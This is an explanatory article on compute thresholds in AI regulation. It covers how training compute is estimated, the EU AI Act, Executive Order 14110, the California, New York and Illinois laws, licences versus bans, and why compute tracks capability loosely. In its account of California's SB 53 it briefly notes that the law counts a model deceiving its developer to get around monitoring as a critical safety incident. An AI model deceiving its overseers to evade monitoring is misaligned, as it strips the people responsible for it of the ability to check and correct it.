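# Compute thresholds for AI training: triggers for scrutiny and outright bans

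## Training compute and why rules are written in terms of it

A compute threshold is a rule for artificial intelligence based on how much arithmetic computers perform to train a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule in which a regulator compares some quantity with a fixed value, and whoever exceeds that value faces more scrutiny. A few proposals go much further and forbid training above a compute threshold.

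Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. That is above the level of 10^25 set by the European Union's AI Act, beyond which the developer of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission, test the model and work to reduce the risks it poses. The Act's level is a screening threshold, meaning one above which a developer must report, submit to evaluation or seek approval. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draft a treaty that sets a prohibition threshold instead. It would ban every training run above 10^24 operations, and Llama's training took about 38 times that many.

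### What the number counts

An AI model today consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model examples, measures the error in its output and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, many millions of times. The adjustments require adding and multiplying numbers with a decimal point, and each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by 25 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is one order of magnitude more than 10^25.

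Nobody needs to count the operations one by one. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) derive the usual shortcut in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer performs about two operations for each parameter. Working backwards from the error to the adjustments costs about twice as much again, or four operations per parameter. That makes six operations per parameter for each token of training text:

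training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps the main public database of AI models, lists the same figure for one member of Meta's Llama 3 family. This is below the European threshold, so the run's compute alone would not trigger notification in the EU, but it is about six times the draft treaty's limit.

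The shortcut ignores the extra computation that very long texts require. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those parameters count. Erben and colleagues checked the shortcut on Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the top speed of each chip, the length of the run and the fraction of top speed that the chips achieve in practice, usually 20% to 60% for language models. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, and an H100 can perform close to 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of top speed, those chips would need about 67 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.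 They propose that developers report both figures, since a large gap would point to an error or an undercount. A factor of 1.4 hardly matters when the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but it does matter for a developer whose run ends up just under a threshold.

### Totals, speeds and stages

Training compute is measured in FLOP, the total number of operations performed during training. This is easy to confuse with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at 312 trillion operations a second. A developer can reach the same total with few chips over a long time or many chips over a short one.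 In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest site in December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs each month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

Some rules also cover processing speed. A 2023 United States executive order, since revoked, required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, and set a separate threshold for training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposed international agreements, lists two that would cap processing speed in addition to total training compute. A speed limit restricts what a developer could do with its chips in general, not just how much compute it can use for training.

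The total also depends on which stages of a model's development and use one includes. Pre-training is the main run, in which the model learns from a huge and varied body of data. Post-training is the training that follows, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a numerical reward for good answers. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks, and it doesn't change the model's parameters.

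Whether post-training compute should count toward a threshold is disputed. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training. They argued that post-training usually added about 1% to the total, and that many firms fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so recounting each time would be a burden with little benefit. They also granted that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The AI Act's preamble includes fine-tuning and even the generation of synthetic training data. By 2025, the argument that post-training adds little compute looked weaker. Erben and colleagues estimate about 1% for Llama 3 but report about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length before answering. They recommend counting, by default, all computation that directly changes the released model's parameters, and leaving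 out abandoned experiments.

Training compute does not include the computation used for inference. A single answer takes very little computation, but a popular model gives so many that their total can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing threshold rules and found none that attaches a duty to inference.

### Why regulators chose this measure

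Training compute is watched mainly because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. The link is loose, and Heim and Koessler themselves call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Regulators chose it because it has practical advantages over the alternatives.

A developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts. A run large enough to pass a threshold costs millions of dollars and ties up thousands of chips for months, so the developer has to plan the model's parameters, data and hardware in advance. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically know that a model will pass a threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins. A regulator can then act before the model exists, or at least require the developer to protect it against theft from the first day of training.

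Outsiders can in principle check a developer's compute figure. A company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, so it can confirm the scale of a training run without seeing the model's design or training data, which developers guard closely. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that existing rules rely on developers' own figures and that no jurisdiction has set up an independent technical check.

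Training runs that use more compute also tend to cost more, so a compute threshold can spare small firms and university laboratories. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26. Their estimates use 2024 rental rates that they considered optimistic, and exclude staff and earlier experiments. Because the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, a fixed threshold gradually reaches smaller developers.

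Training compute is also hard to game, because a developer who cuts it while keeping the same methods ends up with a weaker model. A score on a particular test is easier to game, since a developer might be able to lower it without making the model much less capable. Better methods do reduce the compute needed for a given ability, but Heim and Koessler treat this as ordinary progress in the field, not evasion.

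Regulating capability, meaning what a model can do, would be more direct than regulating compute, but capability can't be tested until the model exists. A thorough test also requires post-training, to bring out abilities that the raw model does not readily show. Before training, regulators can only forecast capability, and Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. Heim and Koessler conclude that a first filter has to use something a regulator can measure early and cheaply, which for now excludes capability tests. This argument is strongest for rules that allow or ban a training run before it starts, when compute is one of the few facts available. For rules on releasing a finished model, capability tests can be ready in time, and compute mainly saves the effort of testing every model.

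Other fields also use rough numbers to decide whom to examine. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they create for society, though reaching that number does not in itself make a platform harmful.

### Two ways to be wrong

Any fixed compute threshold will misclassify some models. A false alarm is a harmless model or training run that a rule treats as dangerous. For example, a rule with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP that translates and summarises well but would be of no use to anyone building a weapon. A miss is a dangerous model or run that a rule treats as harmless. The same rule would not cover a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that, after a little post-training, could break into a hospital's computers and shut them down.

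Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would cover the intruder, but also many more harmless models. Raising it to 10^26 would exempt the translator, but also a larger number of dangerous models. How much harm a mistake does depends on what the rule requires of the models it covers. A false alarm may mean some weeks of testing and paperwork, or it may mean that nobody is allowed to build a harmless model.

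### The scale from 10^22 upwards

The lowest threshold in the draft treaty is 10^22 FLOP, above which a training run would need approval and monitoring. The largest published estimates of training compute are more than 10,000 times higher. In the table, the figures for the two DeepSeek models and gpt-oss-120B are those that Scher and colleagues use, and the rest are estimates from Epoch AI.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reference point | Release | Quality of the figure |
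|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^22 | 16 H100 chips running for about a week | – | arithmetic |
| 7.2 × 10^23 | smallest Llama 3 model (Meta) | April 2024 | estimate |
| 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | estimate |
| 4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | estimate |
| 5 × 10^24 | gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | August 2025 | estimate |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | low precision |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | high precision |
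| 6.4 × 10^25 | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | low precision |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | speculative |
| 4.6 × 10^26 | Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | high precision |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | approximate |

The dates do not run in order. DeepSeek-R1 came out almost two years after GPT-4 and took about a fifth of the compute.

Almost all these numbers are outsiders' estimates, because developers rarely publish their own. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed had passed 10^25 FLOP, and it lists only one, Inflection-2, with a total reported directly by the developer. It calculated others from published parameter and token counts or from what it knew of the hardware. Where developers had released too little for that, Epoch estimated compute from the model's test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models with known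 totals, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch gave no number for OpenAI's o1 and o3. Another 22 models might have passed 10^25 FLOP. In Epoch's database, a "confident" figure means one within a factor of three of the true value, and a "speculative" one may be off by a factor of 30.

Compute figures are least certain for the largest training runs. Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 FLOP, and in September 2026 Grok 4 was still the largest run on Epoch AI's summary page, more than a year after its release. According to the same page, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Either that growth has slowed or developers have completed larger runs without publishing the totals, and there isn't enough public information to tell which. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has said that leading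 models use roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), but this is his claim, not a documented estimate. Regulators still depend on developers to calculate whether a particular run passed a threshold.

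## What crossing a threshold can require: a report, an evaluation, a licence or a stop

A developer who calculates that a planned training run will pass a compute threshold may have to send a form to a regulator or cancel the run. Laws and proposals attach at least six consequences to thresholds, and any of them can apply at the same number, such as 10^26 FLOP.

### Six consequences

A notification rule requires the developer to tell an authority or the public that a model or a training run exceeds the threshold. The developer can continue without waiting for a reply. Some rules also require details about the run, such as how the developer protects the model's parameters against theft.

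A duty to evaluate requires the developer to test what the model can do, for instance whether it can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. A rule can require these tests without setting a standard that the model must meet. Usually the developer must also record the results, publish them or give them to a regulator, and many rules also require the developer to reduce the risks that the tests reveal.

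Under a rebuttable presumption, the law classifies every model above the threshold as risky unless the developer shows otherwise, and that classification brings duties. A developer with good evidence that a particular model is harmless can ask the authority to remove the classification.

Under licensing, or prior approval, a developer may not start a training run until an authority agrees to it. The authority reviews each run and can attach conditions, such as tests at set points during training.

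A prohibition with exemptions forbids every training run above the threshold except those in classes the rule defines in advance, such as runs for models that only read medical scans. A developer must show that its run belongs to an exempt class. Proof that a general-purpose model is safe would not help, because safety is not the condition for the exemption.

Under an absolute prohibition, a developer could dispute the regulator's count of the training compute, but no other fact about the run would matter.

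The table shows, for each of the six, what happens to a run if the authority does nothing, who has to prove what, whether the rule takes effect before or after training, and whether a false alarm can be undone. It leaves out misses because no rule can undo a miss that has already killed people.

| Consequence | If the authority does nothing | Who must prove what | Before or after training | Can a false alarm be undone? |
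|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | The run goes ahead | The developer states the facts; the authority must justify any further step | Either | Yes, at the cost of some paperwork |
| Duty to evaluate | The run goes ahead | The developer must produce test results | Mostly after, since tests need a model | Yes, though the time and money for tests are gone |
| Rebuttable presumption | The run goes ahead, with extra duties | The developer must show that the model is not dangerous | Either, but the best evidence comes after | Yes, by a successful rebuttal |
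| Prior approval | The run cannot start | The developer must show that the run meets the conditions | Before | Yes, by a later approval, but not the delay |
| Prohibition with exemptions | The run cannot start | The developer must show that the run belongs to an exempt class | Before | Only if the run fits an exemption |
| Absolute prohibition | The run cannot start | Nothing that the developer could prove would help, except a lower compute figure | Before | Only by changing the rule for everyone |

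An authority may fail to act because it is short of staff or cannot decide. Developers can then keep training under notification, a duty to evaluate or a presumption, but under a licensing scheme they cannot carry out any run above the threshold, even a harmless one.

Timing also affects what evidence a developer can offer. A developer applying for a licence before training has no finished model to test, so it can offer only forecasts, test results from smaller models, and plans for security and for halting the run if something goes wrong. A developer rebutting a presumption after training can show test results for the model itself.

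### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, was mainly a notification rule. Heim and Koessler quote its two thresholds for models as more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in general, and more than 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences. Including integer operations, which are arithmetic on whole numbers, stops developers from avoiding the rule by switching away from floating-point arithmetic. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised model trained with far less compute could still help someone design a pathogen.

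Companies had to tell the federal government about current or planned work on any model above these levels. They also had to report how they protected the model's parameters and share the results of any red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order did not require companies to red-team or secure their models, but Heim and Koessler argue that it pushed them to do both, since a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

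By July 2024 no company had officially reported a model above 10^26 FLOP, and outside estimates put one biological model above 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 FLOP, came out a month later. By public estimates, no model released while the order was in force crossed its general threshold, though companies may have reported planned runs to the government during that time.

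### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act uses compute as evidence of capability. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

Evidence other than training compute can count for or against the developer. The European Commission can classify a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold, so its developer may still face the duties. The Commission considers criteria such as the number of parameters, the quality and amount of training data, and the number of users.

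Article 52(1) requires the developer to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks, if a model has passed the threshold or will pass it. It is unclear when the two weeks should begin, since a developer's plans can change. Erben and colleagues suggest starting them when the developer commits resources to the main training run, and want the Commission to clarify how certain the developer must be that the run will pass the threshold. Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

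Article 52(2) lets a developer contest the classification. The developer of the harmless translation model in the earlier example, which took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, has to notify the Commission but can submit evidence that the model poses no systemic risk. Heim and Koessler explain that if the rebuttal succeeds, the developer can stop the evaluations and drop any security precautions it took because of the classification. Articles 51 to 55 do not require the developer to get the Commission's permission to train the model in the meantime. A false alarm therefore burdens the developer with paperwork, evaluations and precautions only until the Commission decides.

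Heim and Koessler think compute is too crude to determine which safety measures a model finally needs. They see a possible difficulty in Article 55, whose general duty to reduce risks could give compute that role. They would like the codes of practice, which spell out the Act's duties in detail, to tie particular measures to evaluation results.

The threshold of 10^25 FLOP may already be too low for its purpose. Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold that covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. Article 51(3) provides for updates as technology develops, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the scope of developers' obligations left the number unchanged, and *Beyond Training* still listed it as the level in force in September 2026.

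### California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's summary, notes that they took this number from the general threshold in the revoked executive order. All three laws count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes toward the total, which Heim and Koessler had advised against.

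The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in effect since January 2026, sets two levels of duty. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a report, no later than the model's release, that lists the languages the model handles, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe.

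The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident of certain kinds that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each release and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

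California requires evaluation only indirectly. The developer chooses the tests and sets its own limits, and the state can seek a penalty if the developer breaks its own framework. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the approach "very light-touch" and the bill much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed. The Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future, which may require another law.

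New York's original law applied to models above 10^26 operations whose compute cost more than $100 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered models made by distillation (using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one) if the compute cost more than $5 million. An amendment replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. LegiPlex, a legislative tracker, dates the amendment to 27 March 2026.

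As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer has a separate rule for distilled models. Distillation can produce a capable model with relatively little compute, so the act is now more likely to miss capable models. The remaining duties resemble California's, except that developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The act exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research.

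Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to require an annual independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including following its own framework, and describes any material departures. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe and cannot stop its release.

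| Instrument | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological sequence data | Report plans, security measures and red-teaming results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify within two weeks, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Duties have applied since August 2025 |
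| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a report at release; report incidents within 15 days; above $500 million revenue, publish and follow a safety framework | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | Disclosure statements from January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

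None of these five instruments forbids a training run because of its size. The list of threshold rules in *Beyond Training* contains no such ban either, but it covers only the AI Act, the executive order and an emerging British code that is not law. Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that would use training compute as one criterion for identifying "critical AI", which would be subject to stricter safety and security duties. Some proposals, such as the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, would ban large runs outright.

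### A filing duty worded as a ban

One provision in New York looks like an exception because, taken alone, its wording forbids large developers from training frontier models unless they meet certain conditions. Under the New York State Senate's text, "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and payment of its share of the regulator's costs.

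The statement must list the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three people officials can contact. It does not have to describe the danger of any model, and under this provision the office that receives the statement cannot reject it because a model is dangerous. A company can satisfy the condition by filling in the form and paying.

The penalty for failing to file also suggests a notification duty rather than a licence. It can be $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the unpaid charges. A year's penalty is about half a percent of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimate for the chips in a run of 10^26 FLOP. Illinois has a nearly identical filing rule, and an earlier version of the Illinois bill set the same daily penalty. Despite the wording, both states have created a notification duty. It would become a licensing scheme if officials could demand proof of safety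 and turn away companies that failed to provide it.

### A licence that nobody gets

Suppose a country requires approval for every training run above 10^26 FLOP, and its regulator has never approved one. If the regulator rejected each application for faults in the planned run, such as weak security or missing tests, a better-prepared applicant could still succeed, and the country has a licensing scheme with strict standards. But the rule is in effect a ban, even if the law calls it licensing, if the regulator demands proof that nobody can give before training, such as predicting with certainty everything the model will be able to do.

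The number of rejections doesn't show which of these is true, because every applicant so far may have been careless. The conditions for approval and the regulator's written reasons can help. Another check is to ask the regulator to describe an application it would accept, because developers can't prepare one if the regulator can't describe it.

The effect of a licence requirement also depends on the regulator's deadline and what happens if the regulator misses it. If an application is approved automatically after 60 days without a reply, the developer in effect gives notice and waits. If no reply counts as refusal, the regulator can block every large run by not replying.

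### A ban that a vote can lift

A treaty might forbid training runs above 10^26 FLOP until two thirds of its members vote to end the ban. The option to end it by vote doesn't by itself weaken the ban, since any legislature can also repeal its own laws.

If a treaty's members vote only on the general rule, a run above the threshold stays illegal until enough governments want to change the rule for everyone, even if the developer has excellent evidence about that run. If the members examine individual runs and can approve one while the others remain illegal, the treaty is a licensing scheme in which a group of governments acts as the regulator.

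The AI Act contains milder forms of both kinds of change. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP under Article 51(3), the translation model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer fall under the presumption, even though nobody had examined it. Article 52(2) leaves the threshold where it is but lets the developer of that one model avoid the duties by presenting evidence.

The voting rule can also favour one side. If a ban lapses after two years unless members renew it, its supporters have to keep building a majority, and a deadlock ends the ban. If it lasts until members repeal it, the developers and governments who want larger runs have to build the majority, and a deadlock leaves the ban in place.

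### A reporting duty that keeps developers below the line

A reporting requirement doesn't prohibit training, but the cost of complying can still discourage developers from crossing the threshold. If compliance cost $1 million per model, it would add about 14% to the chip costs of a training run at 10^25 FLOP, but only 1.4% at 10^26 FLOP, based on Heim and Koessler's estimates.

With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 could trim it by about a tenth, avoid the duty and end up with a slightly weaker model. A developer planning a run of 10^26 would have to give up nine tenths of the compute, and would probably pay the million dollars instead. A moderately expensive duty therefore discourages mainly the runs slightly above the threshold. To keep everyone below the threshold, the duty would have to cost about as much as developers hoped to gain from crossing it.

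The American state laws seem to add little to the cost of training a model. Smaller developers can include the required information in documents that the industry already publishes with its models. The heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The cost of complying with Article 55 of the EU AI Act could matter more, because the EU's threshold is ten times lower and covers cheaper training runs.

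It would be hard to tell whether developers were limiting training compute to avoid a threshold's requirements. A cluster of models just under the threshold would be one sign, but outside estimates of training compute are often too rough to show one, and developers below the threshold don't have to report their totals. If regulators make reporting so expensive that developers stay below the threshold, they lose information about models almost as large as the ones they cover.

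Even under a very expensive reporting duty, the developer decides whether to train the model. A company that thinks its model is worth the cost can go ahead without persuading a regulator, which it couldn't do under a ban.

### What separates a trigger from a ban

A threshold is a trigger if crossing it leads to duties or an inquiry, and evidence about the run can affect what happens next. It is a ban if a run above it stays illegal whatever the developer can show about that run. A licensing threshold is therefore a trigger as long as a good enough application can succeed. A prohibition with exemptions is a ban for every run outside the exempt classes.

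The consequences also differ in who bears the burden while the authority decides. Under notification or a presumption, the developer can train the model in the meantime, and the public bears the risk that it is dangerous. Some deadlines are long enough for this to matter. A developer in California can take 15 days to report a critical safety incident that poses no imminent danger to life, while New York will allow three. Under a ban, the authority makes no decision about the run, so the developer is delayed for as long as the rule lasts.

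A licence requirement makes the developer bear the cost of waiting for approval. At Heim and Koessler's rate of $7 million for each 10^25 FLOP, the chips for a 67-day run the size of Llama 3.1 405B cost roughly $400,000 a day. If they stood idle during a six-month application, the developer would lose about $70 million, more than two and a half times the chip cost of the run. The loss would be smaller if the developer could use the chips for other work, or if the regulator answered sooner. If the regulator decided within the one to three weeks of warning that Erben and colleagues expect developers to have, the chips would stand idle for hardly a day.

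## How loosely training compute tracks dangerous capability

More training compute usually produces a model that predicts text with less error. Models with less error can usually do more, and more capable models can usually do more harm. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on this basis, though they grant that compute is a rougher proxy for risk than for capability.

### From compute to prediction error

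In pre-training, a language model repeatedly guesses the next token of a text. Researchers measure its error, called the loss, on text kept out of the training data. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero, but no model can do this because what people write is not fully predictable.

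Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as training compute grows. For models built with the same method and the same kind of data, the curve is smooth and has roughly this form:

loss ≈ E + a / C^b

Here C is training compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. The rest of the loss falls slowly as compute grows. If b were 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute would reduce it by 11%, and halving it would take about a million times as much. But it falls predictably, so a developer can fit the curve to small runs and forecast the loss of a larger one.

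The link between training compute and loss is the tightest of the three, but it loosens when the method changes, because a and b change too. A developer with better data or a better design gets a lower loss from the same compute, so a regulator who knows only the compute, C, cannot work out the loss.

Comparing losses between companies is also difficult. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal code. Other developers test on other texts and split them into tokens differently, which changes the average loss. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's only because it splits text the same way and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft reported a loss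 of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, about the same as for the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From prediction error to capability

Pachocki's figures also show how hard it is to infer a model's abilities from its loss. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, this means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91 (40%) and could reason usefully in steps. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76 (47%), began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

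Pachocki stresses that it was not clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these losses. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be. A regulator could therefore have a good forecast of a planned model's loss and still not know whether the model could break into a hospital's computers.

Models can also become much more capable while the loss hardly moves. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Over the same period, the length of programming task that OpenAI's best model could complete, measured by how long a human programmer would need, rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, a roughly ninetyfold gain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) reports these figures,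 which come from METR, a research group that tests AI models.

The comparison may exaggerate the gap. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer on average, each is harder to predict, and the chart would miss some real progress. The sample of held-out text was also small. Still, only a very large correction to the loss could account for a jump from minutes to hours. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years to post-training and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

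Across companies, too, the model with more compute isn't always better. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model that Anthropic had released a few months earlier. This is one analyst's view of what OpenAI thought, and it covers only coding, but GPT-4.5 was among the largest models of its time.

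Measuring the scatter well would require reliable compute totals for many models released at about the same time. The public totals are too rough for that, since Epoch AI's speculative estimates can be off by a factor of 30. Capability scores are also rough. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, but Lee notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection. When two models with equal compute get different scores, some of the difference may be measurement error.

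Over a large enough range, capability still clearly rises with compute. Lockwood notes in *GPT 4.5* that OpenAI staff have described each whole-number step in the GPT series as about a hundredfold increase in compute. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, and GPT-4 could reason in steps. Nobody would expect a model trained with 10^21 FLOP to compete with one trained with 10^26. This trend is less useful to regulators because the legal thresholds are only one order of magnitude apart, and over that range the method can matter as much as the compute.

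### Training afterwards and computation at use

Much of the capability that loss does not measure comes from post-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that reinforcement learning cannot affect the pre-trained model's loss because it comes after pre-training. He sees this as a drawback of any limit based on loss, although he calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. Pachocki concedes the same point about step-by-step reasoning, which makes a model far more capable without reducing its loss.

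A limit on total training compute would count reinforcement learning if the rule includes post-training, but it would understate how much that training adds to capability. If, as Heim and Koessler report, post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and excellent post-training might match one trained with 10^26 FLOP without it.

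GPT-5 is the best-known case of a more capable model with less pre-training. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less pre-training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. If OpenAI had followed its earlier pattern, the run would have taken about 10^27 FLOP. Transformer attributes the smaller run to a shortage of chips and to researchers having found more efficient ways than pre-training to turn compute into performance. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, which the company also needed for experiments and serving users.

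Both reasons may be temporary, and Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. But for at least one generation, compute and capability moved in opposite directions at a leading company.

A small model can also benefit from compute that does not appear in its own total. According to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, the research firm SemiAnalysis claimed in 2024 that Anthropic had finished training a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but used it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of releasing it. Large models are much more expensive to run, so a company that can transfer most of a large model's abilities to a smaller one has little reason to release the large one. Depending on how a rule treats synthetic data, the smaller model's total might not include the compute used to train the larger model.

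Computation during use further weakens the link between training compute and dangerous capability. A developer or user can let a model reason for longer, or have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once may require only 10^24 in a model that does more computation during use, though these figures are illustrative rather than measured. The user has to pay for the extra computation on each new task, so such a model may be dangerous in the hands of a wealthy group and nearly useless to a lone criminal, a difference that a training threshold cannot capture.

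The same paper describes four ways, collected by Pistillo and Villalobos, for a developer to get a leading model's abilities while staying below a compute threshold. The developer can use a lot of compute when running the model, fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of existing models, or enlarge an already trained model. The last three depend on whether the rule counts the compute that went into the earlier model, but no definition of training compute helps with the first.

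### From capability to risk

Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure risk, but Heim and Koessler give two reasons to expect more capable models to be more dangerous. Many abilities have both good and harmful uses, so a model that finds software flaws can help an attacker as much as a defender. People also use more capable models more widely and rely on them more, so failures do more damage.

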